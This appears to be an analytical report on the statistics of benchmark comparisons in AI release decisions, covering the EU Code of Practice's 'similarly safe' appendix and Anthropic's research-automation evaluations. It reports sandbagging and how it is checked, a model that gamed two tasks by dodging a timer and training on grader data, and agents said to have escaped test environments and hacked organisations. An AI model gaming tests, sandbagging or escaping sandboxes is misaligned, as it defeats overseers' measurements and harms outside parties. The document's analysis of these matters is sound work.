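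Refusal rates also differ between models. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at one of them, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. *ABC-Bench* corrected the scores for refusals and marked results as low-confidence when a model had refused at least half the attempts.

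Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as good practice. Outside evaluators often cannot test such a version. For example, when they tested Fable 5, Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards.

### Unequal tools and computing resources

The software that runs an agent can change its score by more than a typical margin. CAIS ran models on SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a simple agent program that gives every model the same command line. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3 percent with it and 50.7 percent with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. For two larger models, CAIS's results and the developers' own figures disagree about which is better:

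| | Terminus-2 for both models | Developers' own figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 minus Opus 4.6, in points | −6.2 | +4.3 |

If each figure came from one run of all 731 public tasks, an unpaired one-sided test would find GPT-5.4 significantly worse in the first column (p = 0.009) and significantly better in the second (p = 0.049). Neither p-value indicates that the setup caused the reversal.

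Giving both models the same software can be unfair, because it may suit one of them better. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the drop did not reflect a lack of ability. A developer deciding on safeguards could compare the two models under identical conditions and again with the best setup found for each, since attackers can choose their own tools.

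Smaller differences in computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's experiments, five times as much memory raised SWE-bench scores by 1.5 points. The company recommends being sceptical of score differences below 3 points on agentic coding tests until evaluators have documented and matched the setups. It notes that this uncertainty adds to the usual confidence interval.

The direction of the error depends on which model had the worse setup. Reusing an old score for the reference model, obtained with weaker tools, will overstate the candidate's improvement, while testing the candidate hurriedly with unfinished software will understate it.

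### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. If only the candidate sandbags, the test understates the rise in capability, and the developer may leave out needed safeguards.

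Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. Another Claude model graded them, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases, which implies a rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But that limit covers only cases the reviewers could recognise, and Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected.

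Mowshowitz suggests comparing dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. If a model does well in ordinary biology but poorly on a closely related dangerous task, the gap needs an explanation. This comparison would not help if the model underperformed on both.

### Flawed tasks and graders

A grader that rejects correct answers lowers scores, and usually lowers the stronger model's score more because that model has more correct answers to lose. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 35.5 percent of them, about 49 tasks or a tenth of the whole benchmark, had tests that were too strict in this way. Such tasks make a true rise look smaller, as the software fault did in the earlier example. A grader that accepts wrong answers makes the rise look larger if the candidate is better at exploiting it.

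Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed them, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). The stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for a release decision, because two models can keep their order while the gap between them grows past the margin, and a 12-point increase can move a model over a fixed cutoff.

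Missing items can cause similar problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. The other 23 tasks could account for up to 4.6 percentage points of the full score. In a paired comparison, the evaluator can at least use the same 477 tasks for both models. Finding faulty graders is harder. It takes experts, and even a careful review can miss some, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

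### Saturation

Near the top of a benchmark's scale, a large gain in ability raises the score only slightly. The logistic curve in the simple mixed model described earlier shows why. With ability θ and item difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose a benchmark has 400 equally difficult items and the two models' errors are independent. In every row of this table, the candidate's ability is one unit higher than the reference's, so its odds of answering an item correctly are 2.7 times the reference's. The last column gives the power of a one-sided exact McNemar test at the 0.05 level.

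| Reference's θ − b | Reference's score | Candidate's score | Difference, in points | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | Over 99% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | About 97% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | About 70% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | About 30% |

A non-inferiority test does not solve this problem. If the reference model scores above 95 percent, no candidate can score 5 points higher, so with enough benchmark questions the test would clear every candidate, however capable.

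The developer could set the margin in units of ability instead of points. In the last row, the candidate would be right on about seven of the questions where the two models disagree and wrong on about three. The 95 percent interval for the change in its odds of a correct answer would run from a factor of 0.6 to a factor of 9. That interval is too wide to clear the model, and it shows that the benchmark measures the size of the gain very imprecisely.

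Benchmarks can saturate below 100 percent because some items may be faulty. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated at 94 percent.

The remedy is to add harder items. Terminal-Bench calls a task saturated when every model of the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. Version 4.0 removed two saturated tasks and six others, and fixed 19. Terminal-Bench requires evaluators to rerun every model after such changes, so a developer can continue a comparison only while the reference model is still available. The new items can also be too hard, because the logistic curve is also flat at the bottom, where both models fail almost everything.

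### Whether the items measure the dangerous ability

All of these errors affect how well a score reflects performance on the benchmark's tasks. The tasks themselves may also fail to measure the dangerous ability, which is a problem of construct validity. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on VCT questions in their own specialties. Yet the trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit in laboratory work from models of about the same period, although it was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

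A benchmark can also understate what a model can do in practice. In one ABC-Bench task, the model writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. In three real experiments with harmless DNA, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high worked every time, a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because a person in the laboratory sent error messages back to the model until the program ran. However, three successes in three experiments are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent.

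In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain why benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. Developers can train models for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. An agent may also fail because of a website's robot check or a small budget, obstacles that a person could easily remove.

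Kapoor and colleagues propose adding a few long, realistic tasks. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and they then study its work in detail. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. This shows the task is possible, but one trial is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cannot cleanly rank models, so they are a poor way to measure a difference between a candidate and a reference.

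Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test can be useful without measuring the whole dangerous ability. If making a weapon requires a certain skill and a model clearly lacks it, the model cannot supply that skill, whatever its other strengths. The Frontier Model Forum calls tests for such skills bottleneck assessments. If a model fails every task in a reasonably long bottleneck assessment, no one has to estimate how a high score would translate into harm.

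The reply is sound when the skill is necessary and the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities well. The Forum warns that experts may choose the wrong bottleneck, that a model may pass later with better tools, and that an attacker could combine two models with different strengths. The argument also becomes less useful as models improve, and recent ones no longer fail tests such as the VCT.

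### Including bias in the calculation

A developer who can put a limit on the bias can add it to the upper bound. Let B be the largest amount by which the test might plausibly understate the candidate's rise. The developer then clears the candidate only if

d̄ + 1.645 × SE + B < M

If the two models are equally capable, the test is in fact unbiased, and the models disagree on 15 percent of the items, a 5-point margin and 80 percent power require these numbers of items:

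| Allowance for bias (B), in points | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 370 |
| 2 | 1,030 |
| 4 | 9,300 |
| 5 or more | No number is enough |

An allowance of 4 points would make most dangerous-capability benchmarks too small to clear any model. Improving the measurement usually costs less than adding thousands of items. Retesting a sample of items with larger budgets, a low-refusal model and corrected graders would show how much the scores and the difference between them change, which would help set B. But retesting can't bound the error from undetectable sandbagging or from a dangerous ability that the items don't measure.

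## Written rules that rely on benchmark comparisons

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models in the EU, and following a code of practice is one way to show that they meet these duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

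The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest rule in force that depends on a difference between two models' benchmark scores. Appendix 2 lets a company skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

### The conditions in Appendix 2

A model's "similarly safe" status applies separately to each risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could therefore be "similarly safe" for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

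The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out on July 10, 2025, or the company has completed a full risk assessment of it, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for any other model if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
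- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable.

Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment. This exemption has a limited effect for new leading models, because the older models are weak by the standards of late 2026 and few new leading models would score as low. It is more useful for small, cheap models.

The candidate also has to meet three conditions:

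- The company does not foresee a materially different way for the candidate to cause the harm.
- The candidate's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks are all lower than the reference's or equal to them, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

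A candidate that matches the reference on every benchmark could therefore still fail the last condition if its misuse filters are weaker.

When companies judge the scores, the known differences and their knowledge of the reference, they must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. The Code lists measurement errors and missing information about the reference as example sources of this uncertainty.

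It is unclear whether a "similarly safe" model can be the reference for the next one. A reference newer than July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, but Appendix 2 says "similarly safe" models may have skipped parts of it. If that disqualifies them, companies cannot build the chain described earlier, in which small rises add up over several releases. But a company could argue that its model completed every part that applied to it.

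### What a successful comparison changes

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a company's most capable models | The model has the status for every risk the company identified |
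| Published summary of the report on the model | The model has the status |
| Published summary of the company's safety framework | All the company's models have the status |

The company must still test the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, add any safeguards it needs and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a justification of how both models meet the conditions in Appendix 2.

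The comparison therefore determines how many outsiders check the company's judgment about whether a model needs safeguards, rather than directly settling the question. If the comparison misses an increase in ability, the mistake is harder to discover, because the outside evaluators who might have noticed the increase no longer have to test the model, and the company doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

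If the reference loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference or carry out the duties it skipped.

### What "a negligible margin of error" could mean

Appendix 2 gives no significance level, sample size or numerical margin, although Samwald and colleagues set numbers elsewhere in the chapter, such as at least five random samples of a model's answers from each relevant test and encryption of at least 256 bits.

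The appendix refers to statistics indirectly. Companies must run the benchmarks under the Code's general rules for model evaluations, which require "internal validity". The glossary lists ways to demonstrate it, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping test data out of training. These are only examples, and a company that followed all of them would still have to choose which hypothesis to test.

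Under the strictest reading, the candidate's observed score must not be higher than the reference's. Most models that are acceptable would then fail by chance. A candidate equally capable to the reference would score higher on about half of all benchmarks, so it would pass five independent benchmarks only about 3 percent of the time.

"Margin of error" could also have its usual meaning, half the width of a 95 percent confidence interval. In the 400-item example this is 3.8 points, so a candidate that scored 3 points higher would count as equal. This reading amounts to a difference test and has the flaw described earlier, that larger score increases go undetected on smaller benchmarks. With 50 items and disagreement on 15 percent of them, the margin of error is 10.7 points.

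The word "negligible" counts against that reading, since few people would call 10.7 points negligible. If the margin of error itself has to be negligible, the benchmark needs many items. At the same disagreement rate, a margin of 2 points takes about 1,440 items and a margin of 1 point about 5,800.

The rest of the appendix points towards a non-inferiority test. It allows increases to be disregarded if they do not materially raise the risk, which amounts to a margin, though one defined in terms of risk rather than score points. It also requires a safety margin, so uncertainty counts against the candidate, as it does in a non-inferiority test but not in a difference test.

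This table applies three of the readings to invented results, with a one-sided significance level of 0.05 and a non-inferiority margin of 5 points:

| Items | Only candidate right | Only reference right | Difference, in points | Observed score no higher | No significant rise | Upper bound below 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | −2.0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 50 | 6 | 2 | +8.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
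| 400 | 31 | 29 | +0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 400 | 36 | 24 | +3.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 100,000 | 7,650 | 7,350 | +0.3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

No row gets the same answer from all three. In the first row, the candidate scored lower than the reference, but the test is so small that the upper bound is still 6.7 points.

The chapter's introduction supports the non-inferiority reading. It tells signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and it invokes the precautionary principle where data are poor. A company could answer that the same introduction calls for effort in proportion to the risk, and that the appendix calls for light-weight benchmarks. The exemption would save little work if clearing a minor update took thousands of benchmark items.

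Minor updates are the easiest case for a non-inferiority test because the old and new models' results differ on few items. If an update changes the result on only 4 percent of items and leaves overall ability the same, the test needs about 100 items for 80 percent power with a 5-point margin, and about 620 with a 2-point margin. The test needs more items when the models' results differ more often, which is also when a careful comparison is most needed.

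### Passing on every benchmark

The candidate must pass every relevant benchmark, which makes it harder for harmless models to qualify. With 400 items per benchmark and a 5-point margin, an equally capable candidate passes a single non-inferiority test about 82 percent of the time but passes all five independent tests only about 37 percent of the time. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80 percent would take about 680 items per benchmark.

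A company can also improve its chances by declaring fewer benchmarks relevant. The Code limits this only through the words "relevant" and "state-of-the-art". "State-of-the-art" should at least rule out saturated benchmarks.

Companies also have to choose which version of each model to compare, since the glossary defines a model comparison as one between single versions. The Code's testing rules require that evaluation teams have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, to limit refusals, and enough engineering support to find any refusals and software bugs that lower the scores. The rules also require state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could achieve.

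The same chapter sets a different standard for exemption from the Code's security duties, which protect models against theft. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The company should have to show that its model is worse, meaning that the upper confidence bound on its score minus the downloadable model's score is below zero. If the benchmark has 400 items and the two models' results differ on 15 percent of them, the company's model would have to score at least 3.2 points lower. The Code does not mention benchmarks or a margin for this exemption either.

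### Guidance and enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over these companies on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Appendix 2 can reduce a company's duties in both areas, so a company that relied on it may have had to defend its comparison. The Commission has not named the recipients. Inaccurate or incomplete answers can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of global annual turnover.

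The best-known cases so far concern the behaviour of AI agents rather than benchmark comparisons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies because their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information.

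The Commission has published guidance on other parts of the Code, but apparently none on what counts as a negligible margin of error. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk and includes a detailed checklist. A similar document on Appendix 2 could state a default significance level and explain how companies should justify a margin.

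The AI Office has been stricter about comparisons with competitors. Some company frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which may let the company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. At a meeting with signatories on July 17, 2026, the Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office has not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

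Cyberattacks may be the first risk to get common test methods. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the AI Office has hired a group to develop standard tests of models' hacking abilities. The consulting firm Capgemini leads the group, which includes France's national measurement laboratory. Standard tests would make scores easier to compare, but someone would still have to set the margin.

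*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Appendix 2 is a partial exception, since companies must justify their use of it to the AI Office. But the justification need not be public, and the Code does not require it to include a significance level, a margin or the power of the test.

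### Comparisons that trigger deeper testing

In its April 2025 guidance on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes a similar comparison, which it calls a relative capability assessment. The developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed, and moves on to deeper testing if the new model is materially more capable.

Used this way, the comparison is a screening test that decides which models get deeper testing. Developers can accept many more false alarms than the usual 5 percent, because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing, while a miss means that nobody looks further. For example, if the two models' results differ on 15 percent of 400 items, a one-sided difference test at the 0.20 level would send a fifth of equally capable candidates on to deeper testing and miss only about 4 percent of candidates that are 5 points better.

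These rates are almost the same as those of the non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, but the match depends on the number of items in the benchmark. With 100 items, about a third of the candidates that are 5 points better would avoid deeper testing under the difference test at the 0.20 level, compared with still only about 5 percent under the non-inferiority test. A developer who prefers a difference test for screening should therefore choose the significance level and the number of items together.

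### Numbers in company frameworks

Company frameworks change often, so a number from one of them is only as good as its date. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed these versions in November 2025:

| Company | Framework | Date of version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | April 15, 2025 |
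| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 22, 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | July 14, 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 20, 2025 |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, included a numerical trigger based on a comparison between models. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model could meet this condition with a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed, rather than with its predecessor, kept small increases from adding up unnoticed. The 2026 policy defines its biological thresholds in words.

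The xAI framework of August 2025 required a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help, before it could be deployed. The answer rate measures how well the safeguards work, not how capable the model is, but the statistical problem is the same. Suppose xAI tested 100 such queries. If the company looked only at the observed rate, a system whose true rate was exactly 1 in 20 would pass about 44 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was lower, the system could answer at most one of the 100 queries. With fewer than 59 queries, even a system that answered none of them could not show this.

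Other developers may copy their wording from templates. METR (2025) offers a template safety framework, based mainly on the EU Code, with a section on "similarly safe or safer models". An older METR template has a section on "safely derived models" instead. The current template contains example language and placeholders, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. A company that fills in the section on similarly safe models could specify the benchmarks, number of runs, margin and significance level, which Appendix 2 leaves out.

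### Standards in the United States

NIST's AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, advises evaluators to analyse their results statistically and report the uncertainty. The guidance is voluntary and sets no cutoff for releasing a model or adding safeguards.

California's SB 53, a binding law in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law does not prescribe a benchmark, significance level, sample size or margin. A developer could comply by describing a test of score differences on 50 items, as long as it described the test truthfully and followed its own framework. The statistical quality of the rule would then depend on whether outsiders read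 the description and objected.

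## How developers have used score comparisons in release decisions

Written rules mostly let developers choose the test and margin. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a useful example because the company published its cutoffs and scores for several models and explained why it stopped relying on them.

Until early 2026, a model reached Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. For such a model, the policy required strong protection against theft and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Under the February 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

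### Tests that could only rule an ability out

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on research and programming tasks with fixed cutoffs. A model that fails most of these tasks cannot replace an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic treated a score below the cutoff as evidence that the model lacked this ability. It took a score above the cutoff only as a reason to look more closely, because a model that passes the tasks may still be unable to run a project for weeks.

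These are the main results for three models. The hours are Anthropic's estimates of how long an expert would need to reach the same result.

| Task | Cutoff | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.2 | Not reported |
| Speeding up low-level chip code, best result | 100× (300× = 40 hours) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
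| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model, average | 4× (4–8 hours) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best score | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 90% (40 hours) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Second suite of research tasks, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

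The first row covers a checkpoint below AI R&D-4. The cutoff was solving half of 45 tasks that would each take an engineer more than an hour. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 tasks (47.2 percent) over ten runs, which was below the cutoff. Anthropic gave no confidence interval.

If the within-item variance was 0.10, the item variance was about 0.15. For these 45 tasks alone, the standard error is 1.5 points and the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 49.7 percent, just under the 50 percent cutoff. For the wider population of similar tasks, the standard error is 5.9 points and the upper bound is 57 percent. Ten runs were therefore about enough to show that Opus 4.6 solves fewer than half of these particular tasks, but it would have needed to score about 40 percent to show the same for the wider population.

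Faulty tasks make the result even harder to interpret. OpenAI's audit of often-failed SWE-bench Verified tasks found that 59.4 percent were faulty. If the same share of Anthropic's 45 tasks were faulty, only about 18 would be solvable without luck or memorised answers, and a capable model could stay below the cutoff indefinitely. Anthropic described its 45 tasks as valid, so the true share of faulty tasks may be lower.

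For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran every evaluation in this area 30 times and usually reported the best result. That makes sense when testing for dangerous abilities, because a user can also try many times. But if results follow a bell curve, the best of 30 runs averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so two models' best scores are comparable only if both models had the same number of runs.

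The scaffold mattered even more. On the chip-code task, the best speedup from Opus 4.6 was 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one. The standard result was below the 8-hour mark of 200×, while the experimental result was well above the 40-hour mark. Comparing only the standard results would have made Opus 4.6 look weaker than Opus 4.5, which reached 252×.

### The suite stops being informative

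Opus 4.5 was the first model to roughly reach the cutoffs, and it exceeded the cutoff on the second research suite by 0.004. By April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, recent models had passed all but one of the cutoffs in Anthropic's internal suites. The company published the scores only for comparison with earlier models and did not use them in its decision.

Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways. In the language-model training task, it moved the work into a function outside the timed section, so the timer measured only a lookup. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check the best results. Without those checks, the scores would have overstated the model's research ability.

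### Asking the staff

As the suite lost its value, Anthropic relied more on its employees' opinions. For Opus 4.5 it surveyed 18 people, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. The survey would count as evidence that the model lacked the ability if fewer than half of them thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, and the median estimate was 2×.

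For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people from a wider range of jobs and set no cutoff. Five first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could with three months of better tools. Anthropic contacted these five and found that they had meant an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported the result as 0 of 16. The follow-up may have corrected misunderstandings, but it went only to people who had said yes, so it could only lower the count. Even if the 16 were a random sample, 0 of 16 would be compatible with up to 17 percent of staff holding that view.

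In a survey about Mythos Preview, one of 18 people said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would lower these numbers, but did not do one. In another survey, the geometric mean of technical staff's estimates of their productivity boost was about 4×. This exceeds the 3× cutoff from the Opus 4.5 survey, although the two surveys covered different groups and used different types of average.

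### A significance test with 20 biologists

Anthropic used statistical significance as one of two criteria in a biology trial of Opus 4.6. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology wrote plans for novel biological workflows, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. Anthropic's preregistered cutoff required a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

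Anthropic also reported no significant difference between people who used Opus 4.6 and people who had used Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group, this comparison reliably detects only differences of more than about 1.3 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was no more helpful. The failure of every plan is better evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability, because it does not depend on a significance test.

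In a second trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The average score was 0.50 for the group with Opus 4, which had two days, 0.52 for the group with Opus 4.6, which had three, and 0.61 for the group with Opus 4.5, which had four. Because the groups with more time also scored higher, the effect of the model cannot be separated from the effect of the extra time. Anthropic had also lowered the cutoff from 4.5 critical errors to 1.8, out of a possible 18, which made it harder for a model to cross. The change did not affect the outcome, because the group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, above both cutoffs.

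### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a measure of how fast its models were improving. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. The index uses item response theory, the same idea as the mixed models described earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

performance = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

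Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it, and a steeper slope means scores rise faster around that point. The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model does not need a score on every benchmark, because the scores it does have are enough to place it on the common scale.

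Suppose three benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2, and two models have capabilities of 159 and 161:

| Benchmark difficulty | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| 150 | 85.8% | 90.0% | 4.2 |
| 165 | 23.1% | 31.0% | 7.9 |

Only the harder benchmarks clearly separate the two models. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made its position on the scale uncertain.

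Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots the scores of models that set a new record against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The slope ratio is the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate.

### The upward bend at Mythos Preview

The slope ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models served as the breakpoint. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends on a single new model, announced two months after Opus 4.6.

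Taken alone, most of this range is above the doubling that Anthropic's policy gives as an example of dramatic acceleration. But the policy concerns acceleration caused by AI, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused this one:

- Staff involved in the main advances told Anthropic that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. It gave outside reviewers more detail.
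- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it could not show what that model would contribute to its successors.
- A 4× productivity boost does not produce 4× faster progress, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that the overall speed-up was below 2×, and that doubling progress would take a boost roughly ten times as large.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own shrank when Anthropic looked into them. The company acknowledged some selection bias, because it had followed up only positive claims.

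The productivity argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' productivity. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity and doubling progress takes a 40× boost, the power is about 0.19, and a 4× boost speeds up progress by about 1.3×. If the power were 0.5, a 4× boost would double progress. Anthropic referred to its "best estimates" of this relationship but did not publish a value in the system card, so readers cannot check this step of the argument.

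Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It based this mainly on its daily use of the model, which it said did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability, but said that its policy had not required this.

### What the later models showed

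Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was about 1.0 point above a line through Anthropic's earlier record-setting models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it is larger, and he thought Anthropic had probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. On this view, the jump is a one-off gain and is weak evidence that research has sped up. Anthropic found that the next model, Opus 4.8, did not exceed Mythos Preview either, so it could not change the slope ratio.

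Mythos 5 set the next record in June 2026, when Anthropic gave it an AECI of 161.3 (95 percent interval 157.3 to 165.4). The highest score for any version of Mythos Preview was 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic considered this inconsistent with AI having started a self-reinforcing acceleration, which should have widened the gap.

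In September 2026, Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. It reported that outside testing by METR was consistent with this.

### What a trend through so few models can show

Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview. The earlier trend was a rise of about 13.6 points a year, which would give a gain of 2.3 points over the nine weeks between the two system cards. Double that rate would give a gain of 4.7 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +7.6. The observed gain is almost exactly on the earlier trend, but the data are also compatible with doubled progress and with no progress.

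Both scores use many of the same benchmarks, so a paired calculation would probably give a narrower interval. Anthropic could make this calculation by recording the difference between the two models' scores, or the slope ratio, each time it refits the index.

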